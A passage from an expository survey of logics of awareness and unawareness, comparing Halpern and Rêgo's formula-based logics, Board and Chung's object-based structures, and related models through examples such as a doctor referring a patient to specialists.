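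- The language contains the awareness operator, even if there is only one agent.
- There are two or more agents, even if the language contains only knowledge and "for every".
- The possibility correspondence lacks the Euclidean property, which is the counterpart of the axiom that an agent knows what she does not know.

Validity is decidable when there is one agent, the accessibility relation is Euclidean and the language has no awareness operator. This explains why Kit Fine found his own logic of this type decidable in 1970.

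Halpern and Rêgo prove that validity in the awareness logic is undecidable by translating first-order logic into it. No program can decide validity in first-order logic (the logic of "every" and "some" applied to things), even if the only vocabulary is a single relation R between two things. In the translation, each state stands for a pair of things. A primitive proposition r is true in the state if R holds between the two, and the agent's list encodes which two things they are. "Every thing" becomes "every formula x". A program that decided validity in the awareness logic would therefore decide it in first-order logic too.

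The lists in this construction vary among states that the agent considers possible, and they do not depend only on primitive propositions, so the single-agent proof relies on kinds of awareness that the two conditions exclude. The proof for two agents uses no lists. It uses one agent's possibility correspondence to connect a state that stands for a pair with states for its first and second member, and the other agent's to connect those states with the things in the pair. Conditions on the lists therefore cannot restore decidability with two agents, which is the case that matters for the doctor and the oncologist.

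This limits automatic reasoning but not modelling. We can check that the investor's formula is true in a one-state model without a general decision procedure. For those who need one, Ågotnes and Alechina (2014), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness*, replace the quantifiers with a few fixed statements about awareness and obtain a decidable logic.

### Why nobody can wonder whether she is aware of everything

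In the 2006 logic, sentence 2 ("I do not know whether there is anything I am unaware of") becomes ¬X₁(∃x ¬A₁x) and ¬X₁(∀x A₁x). Under the two conditions on lists, this is false in every state of every model:

1. The agent's list is the same in all the states she considers possible, because she knows what she is aware of.
2. The formulas that x ranges over are also the same in all these states, because there is only one language.
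3. "I am aware of every x" is a comparison of the list with the language, so it is either true in all the states she considers possible or false in all of them. She implicitly knows which.
4. The formula contains no primitive propositions, so she is aware of it and of its negation. Her knowledge is therefore explicit.

So the agent always knows whether she is aware of everything. Schipper calls this a serious limitation for applications, because it is very natural to be uncertain about whether one is aware of everything.

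There are two ways to avoid the conclusion without changing the language, but neither captures what sentence 2 is meant to express. One way is to drop the condition that awareness depends only on primitive propositions, which lets us leave the general formula off the agent's list. She then explicitly knows neither the formula nor its negation, so sentence 2 is formally true. But this is unsatisfactory for the same reason as in unawareness structures, because the sentence describes an agent who does not have the question in mind.

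The alternative is to let her list vary among the states she considers possible. An earlier version of the logic by Ågotnes and Alechina imposed neither condition and could make sentence 2 true with a single language. But suppose the language contains p and q, and the agent considers two states possible, one in which she is aware of both and one in which she is aware only of p. She is then uncertain whether she has a conception of q. The founding father who worries about forgotten rights, by contrast, knows which rights he has thought of and is uncertain whether there are others.

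### A language for each state

The remaining option is to let the language vary. In their revised logic, Halpern and Rêgo assign each state its own set of primitive propositions, an idea they take from Modica and Rustichini. In a given state, "every x" ranges over the quantifier-free formulas of that state's language, and a formula containing a primitive proposition outside that language is neither true nor false. An agent can be aware only of formulas in the state's language, and the two conditions on lists still hold. Since the agent's list is the same in all the states she considers possible, each of these states must have at least the vocabulary she is aware of, and may have more.

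Two states are enough to make sentence 2 true. Let p be a statement the practitioner is familiar with, and let q again be "the new drug would help this patient".

- State s has the language {p}.
- State t has the language {p, q}.
- In both states, the practitioner considers both s and t possible, and he is aware exactly of the formulas that contain no primitive proposition other than p.

In s he is aware of everything, but in t he is unaware of q. He considers both states possible, so he does not know whether he is aware of everything. He is aware of this question, because the formula "I am aware of every x" contains no primitive proposition. So sentence 2 is true in both states, for the right reason.

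The Barcan property fails in s. There, x ranges over formulas built from p, and for every x, he knows that he is aware of x. But he does not know that he is aware of every x, because he also considers t possible, where "every x" includes q. The proof above does not apply here because it assumed that x has the same range in all states. The axiom that whoever is unaware of something knows that he is unaware of something also fails, in t. There he is unaware of q, but he does not know that there is anything he is unaware of, because he considers s possible, where he is aware of everything.

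Halpern and Rêgo replace both axioms with weaker ones. Their version of the Barcan axiom applies to an agent who is aware of the claim that every x has a given property, and who knows of each x *she is aware of* that it has the property. She then knows that if she is aware of everything, every x has the property. For example, suppose the practitioner knows, of each formula he is aware of, that the oncologist is aware of it too. He cannot conclude that the oncologist is aware of everything, but he can conclude that if he is aware of everything, so is she.

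Under the replacement for the other axiom, an agent who is unaware of everything knows that she is unaware of everything. Schipper notes that this looks paradoxical, since knowing it requires being aware of it. The restriction on x resolves the paradox, because the agent is unaware only of every quantifier-free formula, and "I am unaware of every x" contains a quantifier. The axiom is harmless, but it is hard to think of an agent to whom it would apply.

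Formulas without a truth value also complicate modus ponens, the rule for concluding ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ". In the revised logic, a formula counts as valid if it is true wherever it has a truth value. Suppose a model has one state, with the language {p}, and an agent who is unaware of p. Neither "she is aware of p and of q" nor "if she is aware of p and of q, she is aware of everything" has a truth value there. So neither is false in this model, but the conclusion, "she is aware of everything", is false.

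Halpern and Rêgo had to prove that this cannot happen with premises that are valid in all models. They show that a valid formula remains valid if we replace one of its primitive propositions with any quantifier-free formula. We can therefore rewrite the premises in the vocabulary of the state in question and apply the rule there. The substitution result again requires infinitely many primitive propositions. If p and q were the only ones, "whoever is aware of p and of q is aware of everything" would be valid, but replacing q with p would give "whoever is aware of p is aware of everything", which is not valid.

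The undecidability proofs are for the 2006 logic. Ågotnes and Alechina pointed out in 2014 that there was no corresponding result for the revised one.

### Labels for what one cannot describe

In the two-state example, the practitioner considers possible a state whose language contains q, although he has no conception of the drug. This looks like a contradiction, and how one resolves it determines whether the model describes his thoughts or only the analyst's.

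For Halpern and Rêgo, q in state t is just a label. The analyst uses it for a claim about a drug, but for the practitioner it stands for something he is not aware of, which he can count and say a few things about but cannot understand. For him, considering t possible means thinking there may be more than he is aware of.

On this reading, if the practitioner does not understand the labels, he has no reason to use the same one in every state he considers possible. Halpern and Rêgo therefore also propose that for each primitive proposition an agent is unaware of, she should consider possible some state whose language does not contain it. The two-state example meets this condition because the language of s does not contain q.

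If the practitioner is certain that there is something he is unaware of, a single state with the language {p, q} would violate the condition. He must consider at least two states possible, for example one with the language {p, q} and one with the language {p, r}. He is unaware of q in the first and of r in the second, and there is nothing he is unaware of in both. He does not know, even implicitly, that he is unaware of q, since q has no truth value in the second state. Under the new condition, the possible states are enough to keep him from knowing which fact he is missing, as in the lottery, whereas in the investor's one-state model only the list did so.

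The condition also makes the lists redundant. An agent is now aware of a formula exactly when it has a truth value in every state she considers possible, that is, when she implicitly knows "φ or not φ". Heifetz and colleagues define awareness of events in the same way.

Labels have no meaning for the agent, so it should not matter which label goes with which unknown thing, and Halpern and Rêgo show that it does not. Take a model and exchange two primitive propositions, q and r, everywhere: in the languages of the states, in the truth values and in the lists. A formula is true in a state of the old model exactly when the formula with q and r exchanged is true in the same state of the new one. If the practitioner is unaware of both, no formula on his list contains either, so the exchange leaves his list unchanged and he knows the same things as before. This is a good reason to accept labels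 in a model of his thoughts, because nothing he knows depends on the features of q that he could not have in mind.

The number of labels does matter. Suppose the practitioner considers it possible that the oncologist is aware of something he himself is unaware of, and that a geneticist is aware of something both he and the oncologist are unaware of. He then has to consider possible a state whose language contains at least two primitive propositions beyond his own, and one label cannot stand for both. We should count primitive propositions here rather than values of x, because whoever is unaware of q is also unaware of "not q", "p and q" and infinitely many other formulas, so a single unknown drug gives infinitely many values of x.

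The practitioner can also know that the oncologist is aware of something he is unaware of and that she knows it to be true. Changing the truth value of a primitive proposition he is unaware of can therefore change what he explicitly knows, although renaming it cannot. Halpern and Rêgo point out that an agent may eventually have enough partial information about something he is unaware of to describe it and talk about it. People then invent a name for it and add the name to their language, a process that the logic does not model.

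Halpern and Piermont's *Partial Awareness* later took up the case in between with a logic in which an agent can be aware of a concept without being aware of the properties that define it. In this logic, "every" ranges over objects and properties instead of formulas. Halpern and Rêgo also use something similar to labels in their work on games, where a "virtual move" stands for a move that a player knows she is unaware of.

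### The four sentences in both versions

A single state is enough for three of the four sentences, even in the 2006 logic. Let the language be {p, q, r}. The practitioner (agent 1) is aware of the formulas built from p, the oncologist (agent 2) of those built from p and q, and the geneticist (agent 3) of those built from p and r. All three are also aware of the formulas without primitive propositions.

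The practitioner is unaware of something, for example q, that the oncologist is aware of. He considers only this state possible and is aware of both general formulas, so sentences 1 and 3 are true.

Sentence 4 also requires him to know that each specialist is aware of something new to him, and that nothing new to him is familiar to both. The first part holds because one specialist is aware of q and the other of r. For the second part, take any x that both specialists are aware of. Every primitive proposition in x belongs to both {p, q} and {p, r}, so it must be p, and the practitioner is aware of x. The formula for sentence 4 is therefore true, and he explicitly knows it. This gives him a reason to make two referrals, although he is aware of neither q nor r. If we give the geneticist the same list as the oncologist, the practitioner knows that they are aware of the same things, and one referral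 is enough.

In the 2006 logic, he can also be uncertain about the specialists, because their lists may vary among the states he considers possible. For example, he can be unsure whether the geneticist would add anything to what the oncologist is aware of, but he cannot be unsure whether there is anything to add at all. Sentence 2 is always false, and sentence 1 is true of everybody who is unaware of something.

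In the revised logic, the one-state model works as before, so sentences 1, 3 and 4 are still true in it. To satisfy the condition on labels for the practitioner, we have to add a second state that he considers possible, with the same pattern of awareness and the language {p, q′, r′}, where q′ and r′ are new labels. Sentence 2 is true in this two-state model. Sentence 1 now depends on what he considers possible, because he knows that there is something he is unaware of only if every state he considers possible has a richer vocabulary than his own.

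## Board and Chung's unawareness of objects

The practitioner in the previous sections has no conception of a certain drug. He is unaware of the formula "the new drug would help this patient" only because it mentions the drug. Board and Chung (2007), in *Object-Based Unawareness*, therefore put the drug itself into the model. In their view, knowledge usually concerns facts, whereas unawareness usually concerns things. They found this pattern in other economists' examples, such as scientists before Newton who were unaware of gravity and investors who are unaware of regularities in the market.

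On this view, a person is unaware of a statement when it mentions a thing she is unaware of. A legislator who has never thought of a particular loophole cannot know that people can use it to get round his law, and cannot know that he does not know this. He may still know that there are loopholes people can use, because that statement mentions no particular loophole.

The draft became two papers. *Object-based unawareness* (Board and Chung, 2021) develops the logic. A companion paper in the Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design restates the model without a formal language and applies it to insurance contracts and speculative trade.

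### The parts of the model

An object-based unawareness structure contains:

- a set of states;
- a set O of objects, real or hypothetical;
- for each state, the objects that really exist there;
- for each agent and state, the states she considers possible, as in Aumann's model;
- for each agent and state, the objects she is aware of;
- for each state and property, the objects that have the property there.

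An object can be a disease, a contract clause or a legal right, and what counts as existing depends on the application. For someone listing animals, horses exist and unicorns do not. An agent may be aware of things that do not exist, such as unicorns. In the revised logic of Halpern and Rêgo, by contrast, an agent can be aware only of formulas in the language of the state she is in.

The formal language is first-order logic with added operators for awareness and knowledge. Board and Chung write L for implicit and K for explicit knowledge, so the K in the four test sentences can stay as it is. In a given state:

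- "a is so and so" is true if the object a has that property there.
- "Every x is so and so" is true if every object that exists there is so and so.
- Aᵢφ is true if agent i is aware of every object that φ mentions.
- Lᵢφ is true if φ is true in every state that i considers possible.
- Kᵢφ is true if both Aᵢφ and Lᵢφ are.

The important rule is the one for "every". Board and Chung illustrate it with a father who tells his son that horses, unlike goats, have no horns. The boy objects that unicorns have horns, and the father replies that he meant real horses. Logicians call the father's reading *actualist*, because "every" covers only the objects that exist in the state in question. On the *possibilitist* reading, it covers every object in O.

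Letting x range over objects instead of formulas removes two difficulties. Objects do not contain quantifiers, so there is no circularity and x needs no restriction like the one to quantifier-free formulas. Every formula has a truth value in every state, even if it mentions something that does not exist there, so modus ponens needs no special proof.

Agents are always aware of properties, however. "Everything is tall" mentions no object, so everyone is aware of it, even people with no concept of height. A property requires awareness only of the objects it mentions, as "taller than Jim" requires awareness of Jim. In the Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design, Board and Chung sketch a remedy but do not develop it. Someone can be unaware that Yao Ming is tall because he doesn't know who Yao Ming is or because he doesn't understand height. To represent the second case, they would make an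 agent unaware of any event that contains one state but not another when the two states differ only in which objects have the property.

### The axioms

The axiom system in the 2007 draft has four parts, besides ordinary propositional logic.

*Existence.* Everything is real. If every x has a given property, and y is real, then y has that property. The remaining axioms for "every" are the familiar ones that Halpern and Rêgo also use.

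An agent is aware of any statement that mentions no particular thing. If she is aware of two statements, she is aware of their conjunction. If she is aware of a statement, she is aware of every statement that mentions only things the first one mentions.

*Explicit knowledge.* It is implicit knowledge together with awareness.

*Implicit knowledge.* An agent draws conclusions from what she knows as in Halpern and Rêgo's logics, and she knows every provable formula. By a further rule, if we can prove, for arbitrary x, that she knows x has a given property, then we can prove that she knows everything has that property.

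This last rule resembles the Barcan property but is weaker. The Barcan property starts from the objects that exist in the actual state, and it fails here because the agent may consider possible a state in which more objects exist. The rule in the draft starts from what we can prove of an arbitrary x, which holds of every object in every state, so additional objects don't make it fail.

Board and Chung prove that the system is sound (every provable formula is true in every state of every structure) and complete (every formula with that status is provable). For completeness, they build one very large structure out of the language itself:

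1. Each state is a consistent list of formulas that contains, for every formula, either the formula or its negation.
2. The objects are the variables of the language. The object x exists in a state if "x is real" is on the list, and an agent is aware of x if "she is aware that x is real" is on the list.
3. An agent considers possible every state whose list contains all the formulas that she implicitly knows according to the present list.
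4. A formula is then true in a state exactly when it is on that state's list. Any formula that has no proof is missing from some list, and is therefore false in some state.

Step 4 would fail if a list contained "not everything is tall" but no example of a real thing that is not tall. Board and Chung therefore use only lists that contain such examples, and most of the proof shows that enough such lists exist.

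Board and Chung can add the usual assumptions about knowledge one at a time. For implicit knowledge to be true, the agent must, at each state, consider that state possible. Positive and negative introspection correspond to similar conditions on which states the agent considers possible. The logic is complete but not decidable, because its language includes ordinary first-order logic with relations between objects.

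### Which introspection properties hold

The 1998 theorem assumes plausibility, KU introspection and AU introspection. Board and Chung prove plausibility and AU introspection directly from the axioms. AU introspection follows because "she is unaware of φ" mentions the same objects as φ, so an agent who is unaware of φ is also unaware of being unaware of it. Plausibility follows because explicit knowledge requires awareness, so an agent who is unaware of φ explicitly knows neither φ nor that she does not know φ.

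AU introspection can hold in a model where people know they are unaware of something. Some early readers thought it could not because they had a different formula in mind, which Board and Chung spell out: an agent who is unaware that free speech is a human right is also unaware that there is any human right she is unaware of. If this formula were valid, nobody could be aware of her own unawareness. It is not valid, because she can be aware of the general statement, which names no particular right.

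KU introspection needs an additional assumption, because the basic axioms allow implicit knowledge of things that are false. An agent could then "know" that she is unaware of a drug that she is aware of. Board and Chung rule this out by requiring that what an agent knows is true. It would also be enough that she considers at least one state possible and is aware of the same objects in every such state as in the actual one. If she were unaware of the drug in those states, she would then be unaware of it in the actual one, and could not explicitly know anything that mentions it. We should read Board and Chung's 2021 statement that their agents violate none of the introspection properties as including some such assumption.

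The condition that an agent knows what she is aware of has two halves. If she is aware of something, she knows that she is, and if she is unaware of something, she implicitly knows that too. In 2007, Board and Chung could think of no justification for the second half except its similarity to the first. But if the agent's possible states form a partition, as in Aumann's model, the second half follows from the first. If she considers state t possible in state s, the first half implies that she is aware in t of everything she is aware of in s. In a partition she also considers s possible in t, so she is aware of the same things in both states. Board and Chung's doubt therefore matters only when agents can have false beliefs or lack introspection.

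The 1998 proof fails for the same reason as in the logic of lists, because necessitation does not hold for explicit knowledge.

### Events that record what they mention

Economists usually work with sets of states rather than formulas, so Board and Chung restate the model in terms of sets in the Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design. If events were only sets of states, "a dog barked" and "a dog barked, and a cat meowed or stayed silent" would be the same event, although someone unaware of the cat can think only the first. Board and Chung therefore define an event as a pair (R, S). The *reference* R is the set of states in which the event holds, and the *sense* S is the set of objects that its description mentions. The two statements have the same reference but different senses.

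With Ω for the set of all states, the operators are:

- Not (R, S) is (Ω∖R, S). Negation is the ordinary complement, and it mentions the same objects.
- (R, S) and (R′, S′) together make (R ∩ R′, S ∪ S′), which mentions the objects of both.
- A(R, S) holds where the agent is aware of every object in S.
- L(R, S) holds where all the states she considers possible lie in R.
- K(R, S) holds where both A(R, S) and L(R, S) hold.

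All three operators leave the sense unchanged. Each set of objects S has its own contradiction (∅, S), much as each space in an unawareness structure has its own empty event. Someone who is aware of one contradiction therefore need not be aware of all the others.

A property is a function that assigns an event to each object. For example, "is tall" assigns to Ann the event that Ann is tall, whose sense is {Ann}. "Everything is tall" holds in the states where every existing object is tall, and its sense is empty. In general, the sense of a quantified event contains only the objects used to describe the property, not the objects that "every" ranges over.

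This solves the practitioner's problem in an unawareness structure, where "there is something I am unaware of" had to be a disjunction of particular events. We can form the same disjunction here, from "I am unaware of a", "I am unaware of b", and so on. Its sense is the whole set O, so only an agent who is aware of every object can know it, and in her case it is false. The quantified event, by contrast, holds wherever the agent is unaware of some existing object. Its sense is empty, so everyone is aware of it, and an agent knows it if it holds in all the states she considers possible.

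Board and Chung also show that the operators determine the structure. Suppose an awareness operator on events has four properties: awareness of several events with different senses amounts to awareness of one event with all their objects; awareness does not depend on the reference; everyone is aware of events with an empty sense; and the operator leaves the sense unchanged. Then exactly one specification of the objects the agent is aware of in each state produces this operator. Similar conditions characterise implicit knowledge and "every".

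The proof for "every" has to recover which objects exist from the behaviour of the quantifier alone. For a state s and an object a, let P be the property that every object has in every state, except that a lacks it in s. Then "everything has P" is false in s exactly when a exists in s.

### Syntax-free but not event-based

This version contains no formulas, so it is *syntax-free*. But it is not event-based as defined in the first section, because it contains a set of objects as well as states, and because awareness depends on the objects in an event's sense, not on the states in which the event holds. An unawareness structure is both syntax-free and event-based. Halpern and Rêgo's logics are neither, since each agent's list consists of formulas.

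Board and Chung see avoiding lists of formulas as an advantage, because a condition on a list almost restates the corresponding axiom and so does not help us judge whether the axiom is reasonable. A set of objects has a meaning independent of the language, so we can check an assumption both as a claim about the set and as an axiom. This criticism is fair against unrestricted lists but weaker against lists that depend only on primitive propositions, because those also reduce to one set for each agent and state.

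Board and Chung ask whether their agents are aware of every state, and say they cannot answer because their language cannot express the question. But in the set-theoretic version, the algebra contains an event ({s}, ∅) for each state s, and every agent is aware of that event. Whether this makes them aware of s itself depends on whether we can describe s without mentioning any object. Board and Chung note that in many applications not every pair (R, S) represents a proposition, so the algebra may contain events that no one could put into words.

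### The dog and the cat

Board, Chung and Schipper (2009), in *Two models of unawareness*, use a small example to compare these structures with those of Heifetz and colleagues. There are two objects, a dog and a cat, which both exist in every state. The dog may or may not bark and the cat may or may not meow, which gives four states: BM (the dog barks and the cat meows), B (only the dog barks), M (only the cat meows) and N (neither). We assume dogs never meow.

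Agent 1 is aware only of the dog and knows whether it barks, so she considers both B and BM possible when the state is B or BM, and both M and N possible when it is M or N. Agent 2 is aware only of the cat and knows whether it meows, so she considers both BM and M possible when the state is BM or M, and both B and N possible when it is B or N.

There are 16 sets of states and four sets of objects, hence 64 events. Five of them show how the model works:

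| Event | Reference | Sense | Agent 1 knows it in | Agent 2 knows it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barks | BM, B | dog | BM, B | no state |
| The dog barks or it does not | all states | dog | all states | no state |
| The cat meows | BM, M | cat | no state | BM, M |
| Nothing meows | B, N | none | no state | B, N |
| Agent 2 is aware of something agent 1 is unaware of | all states | none | all states | all states |

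Agent 2 implicitly knows that the dog either barks or does not, since this is true in every state, but she does not explicitly know it because she is unaware of the dog. In the other rows, each agent's implicit and explicit knowledge about the dog's barking or the meowing agree.

The events about meowing show the difference between objects and properties. Agent 1 has no conception of the cat, so she cannot wonder whether it meows, but she can wonder whether anything meows. In BM she considers it possible that something does and possible that nothing does.

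Board and colleagues stress that this is the modeller's choice. We could instead suppose that agent 1 believes nothing meows because she cannot think of anything that does. In BM she would then consider only B possible, and her belief would be false. Or we could suppose she is sure something meows, so that she considers only BM possible even in B, where she would be wrong. Without a specific context, they regard none of the three as more appropriate than the others. The model therefore does not explain how someone's awareness should affect her beliefs about things she is unaware of, and the modeller has to supply those beliefs.

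The last row follows from the quantified event. In every state, the cat exists, agent 2 is aware of it, and agent 1 is not, so the quantified event holds everywhere. Its sense is empty, so agent 1 is aware of the event and knows it. The particular event "agent 1 is unaware of the cat" also holds everywhere, but its sense is {cat}. Agent 2 knows this event but agent 1 does not, as KU introspection requires.

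Agent 1 *implicitly* knows that she is unaware of the cat, because she is not aware of the cat in any state she considers possible. As in the one-state model of the investor and the broker, she lacks explicit knowledge of this only because explicit knowledge requires awareness. Suppose instead that only the dog and the cat existed in one of her possible states, and only the dog and a parrot in the other. She would still implicitly know that she is unaware of the cat, but not that the cat exists. She would then know that something exists that she is unaware of, but she would not know, even implicitly, of any particular object that it exists and that she is unaware of it.

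### The founders and the Bill of Rights

In the dog and cat example, each agent is certain that she is missing something. To model an agent who is unsure whether she is missing something, we need states that differ in which objects exist. Board and Chung's example in the 2007 draft comes from the debate over whether the American constitution should include a Bill of Rights. James Iredell thought that listing rights would be "not only useless, but dangerous", because it would imply that the government may infringe any right left off the list.

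Kim-Sau Chung and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow turned Iredell's argument into a game between a legislator, who is the unsure founding father of the first section, and a judge who later interprets his bill. The more elaborate the legislator's list, the more likely the judge is to conclude that the government may infringe a right that is not on it. For some values of the parameters, the game has a unique equilibrium, in which the legislator leaves out even the rights he is aware of. The outcome is the same if he can add a sentence declaring that all unlisted rights are equally sacred.

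Board and Chung model what the legislator knows when he writes. Here the objects are two rights, freedom of speech and the freedom to choose one's own fate.

- In state s, only freedom of speech is a real right.
- In state t, both are real rights.
- In both states, the legislator is aware only of freedom of speech.
- The actual state is s, and he considers both s and t possible.

In s he is aware of every real right, and in t there is a real right he is unaware of. He therefore knows neither that there is a right he is unaware of nor that there is none. He lacks this knowledge because he cannot tell which rights really exist. He is aware of the question, since "there is a right I am unaware of" mentions no particular right.

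If the same rights existed in both states, he would have no such doubt. He would know that he is aware of every right if only freedom of speech existed in both, and that he is unaware of one if both rights did. He would also have no doubt if Board and Chung had let "every" range over all of O. The axioms would then include the Barcan property, and an agent who knows what she is aware of could assign only probability 0 or 1 to there being something she is unaware of.

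Halpern and Rêgo acknowledge that Board and Chung independently noticed this problem with the 2006 logic. Halpern and Rêgo solved it by letting the language vary from state to state, whereas Board and Chung let which objects exist vary. The Barcan property fails in the same way under both solutions.

In both models, an agent can also consider possible a state that contains something he has no conception of. When the legislator considers t possible, the freedom to choose one's own fate is better read as a label for some unspecified further right, because he does not have that particular freedom in mind. Halpern and Rêgo read an unfamiliar proposition the same way.

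### Sillari's first-order logic

The philosopher Giacomo Sillari developed a similar logic at about the same time. His chapter "Models of Awareness" extends Fagin and Halpern's logic of lists to a first-order language in order to represent awareness of unawareness, and proves that useful fragments of the logic are decidable. He interprets it over neighbourhood structures, which give each agent a collection of events that she implicitly knows, rather than a set of possible states. The collection need not be closed under "and", which suits a reading of knowledge as high probability. Someone may be nearly certain, of each lottery ticket, that it will lose, without being at all certain that every ticket will lose. The Barcan property therefore fails even when everyone knows which tickets exist, whereas in Board and Chung's model it fails because different things exist in different states. Board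 and Chung describe Sillari's 2006 version as having the same objects in every state and attaching lists of formulas to agents. Halpern and Rêgo (2009) group his logic with Board and Chung's, as one in which people are aware of objects and the objects vary. Sillari (2008), in *Quantified Logic of Awareness and Impossible Possible Worlds*, also shows that over neighbourhood structures a first-order logic of awareness is exactly as expressive as one with "impossible worlds", which are states where the laws of logic may fail. Either approach can keep an agent from knowing all the consequences of what she knows.

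### The four sentences

The operators in the formal language apply to statements, so "agent i is aware of x" is written as "agent i is aware that x is real". Any other statement that mentions only x would work equally well.

One state is enough for sentences 1, 3 and 4. The only things that exist in it are aspirin, a new drug and a new genetic test. The practitioner is aware only of aspirin, the oncologist of aspirin and the drug, and the geneticist of aspirin and the test.

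Sentence 1 is true because the practitioner is unaware of the drug and the test and considers only this state possible. Sentence 3 is true because the oncologist is aware of the drug. Sentence 4 is true because each specialist is aware of something the practitioner is unaware of, and the only thing both specialists are aware of is aspirin, which the practitioner is aware of too. None of the three sentences mentions a particular object, so the practitioner explicitly knows what they express.

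Sentence 2 needs two states, as in the legislator's case. Suppose only aspirin exists in one state, both aspirin and the new drug exist in the other, and the practitioner considers both states possible. Then he does not know whether there is anything he is unaware of, and he has the question in mind.

The practitioner can also be unsure whether the oncologist is aware of something that he himself is not. Board and Chung claimed in 2007 that the first logic of Halpern and Rêgo rules out both this and sentence 2 if agents know what they are aware of. That claim is mistaken, because only the practitioner's own awareness has to be the same in all the states he considers possible.

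Object-based structures therefore do as well on the four sentences as Halpern and Rêgo's revised logic. They share its limitation that everybody is aware of the general question.

The two models differ in what else the practitioner can think about the things he is missing. In Halpern and Rêgo's model, an unknown drug is represented by statements about it, so he can think only that there is some statement he is unaware of, and perhaps that the oncologist knows it to be true. In Board and Chung's model, "would help this patient" is a property he understands. He can know that something would help this patient and that the oncologist is aware of it while he is not, which is much closer to his actual reason for the referral. One unknown drug also counts as one unknown thing rather than infinitely many formulas, so he can have an opinion about how many such treatments there are.

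In return, we have to assume that he understands every property in the model. This is reasonable for "would help this patient", but not if he lacks a concept, such as a newly discovered mechanism by which drugs can fail. The modeller can treat the mechanism as an object and introduce a relation "works by" between drugs and mechanisms, much as Board and Chung count gravity among the things people were once unaware of. He is then unaware of the mechanism, but he still has to understand the relation.

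## Models with one catch-all statement, or a weaker notion of unawareness

Halpern and Rêgo let "there is" range over formulas, and Board and Chung let it range over objects. Both languages can express far more than a doctor thinks when he refers a patient, and no program can decide which formulas of Halpern and Rêgo's first logic are valid. Several authors have tried simpler approaches. Some add a single fixed statement, such as "I am aware of everything", and give it no internal structure. Satoshi Fukuda instead keeps ordinary events and drops one of the three conditions on unawareness from the 1998 theorem.

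### Full awareness and relative awareness

Ågotnes and Alechina start from the Logic of General Awareness and add two kinds of statement:

- Cᵢ means that agent i is aware of everything.
- Rᵢⱼ means that agent j is aware of everything that agent i is aware of.

Their 2014 version adopts the two conditions on lists and gives each state its own language. An agent's awareness is then determined by a set of primitive propositions. Cᵢ is true in a state if agent i's set contains the state's whole language, and Rᵢⱼ is true if i's set is part of j's. The negation ¬Cᵢ means that i is unaware of something, and ¬Rᵢⱼ means that i is aware of something that j is not.

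In Ågotnes and Alechina's models, a proposition outside a state's language still has a truth value at that state, unlike in the revised logic of Halpern and Rêgo. Modus ponens therefore needs no special proof. Ågotnes and Alechina read a state's language as what people could be aware of in that state. For example, nobody in the Middle Ages could have been aware of the statement that a hydrogen atom has one proton and one electron, but it was arguably true.

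Three of the test sentences have short translations:

- Sentence 1 is X₁¬C₁.
- Sentence 2 is ¬X₁¬C₁ and ¬X₁C₁.
- Sentence 3 is X₁¬R₂₁.

The models from the section on formulas make all three true. In the two-state model for sentence 2, C₁ is true where the language is {p} and false where it is {p, q}.

The logic is decidable, and testing whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-complete. A program can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. Ordinary logics of knowledge for several agents are already this hard, so the new operators don't make the problem harder by this measure. The procedure tries to build a model in which the formula is true. Whenever the formula requires ¬Cᵢ or ¬Rᵢⱼ, the procedure adds a new proposition as a witness, meaning the thing somebody is unaware of. A few witnesses are enough, because the formula can only constrain who is aware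 of a witness.

Because Rᵢⱼ compares only what people are aware of, the logic cannot express a small variation on the story of the investor and the broker, which Yoram Moses pointed out to Ågotnes and Alechina. In this variation, the investor knows that there is something the broker *knows* and he himself is unaware of. Similarly, the logic can express that the practitioner thinks the oncologist has heard of a treatment he has not heard of, but not that he thinks she knows something about it.

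### A conjecture about one's own awareness

People can also be wrong about whether they are aware of everything. Walker's (2011) *Unawareness with "Possible" Possible Worlds* describes two such people. Martha, an inexperienced gambler, understands all the rules of a card game and sees that nobody can beat her hand. She still declines to bet, because she thinks there may be a rule she is unaware of. Eunice, a social worker, has known a family for years. She is confident that she has thought of every relevant concern and that none applies, but she is wrong. Neither is unreasonable, so a model should allow both cases while letting each woman know what she is aware of.

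A model in which the language or the objects vary can represent Martha, because she can think it possible that she is in a state with more rules than actually exist. Walker calls such a state "impossible", because its standard of full awareness differs from that of the actual state. Economists describe a choice by its payoff in each state, and it is hard to say what a bet would pay in a state with a rule that does not exist.

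Walker therefore uses the same propositions in all states and adds a mark, T or F, to each state. The mark records the agent's conjecture about whether she is fully aware there. Truth then has two stages:

1. At stage one, "I am fully aware" is true in a state if the mark is T. All other statements follow the usual rules.
2. At stage two, "I am fully aware" is true if the agent is in fact aware of every primitive proposition. She believes a statement if she is aware of it and it is true *at stage one* in every state she considers possible.

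Stage two determines what is actually the case, and stage one matters only for what she believes.

Martha's model has two states, one marked T and the other F, that agree on everything else. She is aware of every proposition in both states and considers both possible. At stage two she is fully aware in both, but at stage one "I am fully aware" is true only in the state marked T, so she believes neither that she is fully aware nor that she is not. Sentence 2 is true of her, with belief in place of knowledge. Eunice's model needs only one state, marked T, in which she is unaware of some proposition q. She mistakenly believes that she is fully aware. If the mark were F, she would correctly believe that there is something she is unaware of, which is sentence 1.

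The weakness of this approach is that nothing connects the mark with the rest of the model. At stage one, "I am fully aware, and I am unaware of q" is true in Eunice's state. She never notices the contradiction, because she is unaware of q. The impossibility has moved from the states to the agent's conjectures. This is a reasonable trade-off for a theory of choice, because payoffs now depend only on states that could obtain. If we require the marks to be correct, however, the two stages coincide. Walker proves that Martha's doubt is then impossible if she believes that she is aware of whatever she is aware of, as it was in Halpern and Rêgo's first logic.

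### The utility of "none of the above"

Martha's doubt also affects what she does. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2017), Karni and Vierø ask how we could infer such a doubt from a person's choices.

In Karni and Vierø's example, a patient chooses between an established medication and a newly approved one. As far as she can foresee, each either succeeds or fails. Karni and Vierø add a third consequence, x, which means "none of the above". It may stand for one unforeseen side effect, for many or for none. A state specifies the consequence of each medication, so there are nine states, and x occurs in five of them.

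The patient ranks bets as well as medications, and somebody must be able to settle every bet. A bet may therefore promise x, whatever unforeseen consequence turns up, only in the five states where one does, because in the other four there would be nothing to deliver.

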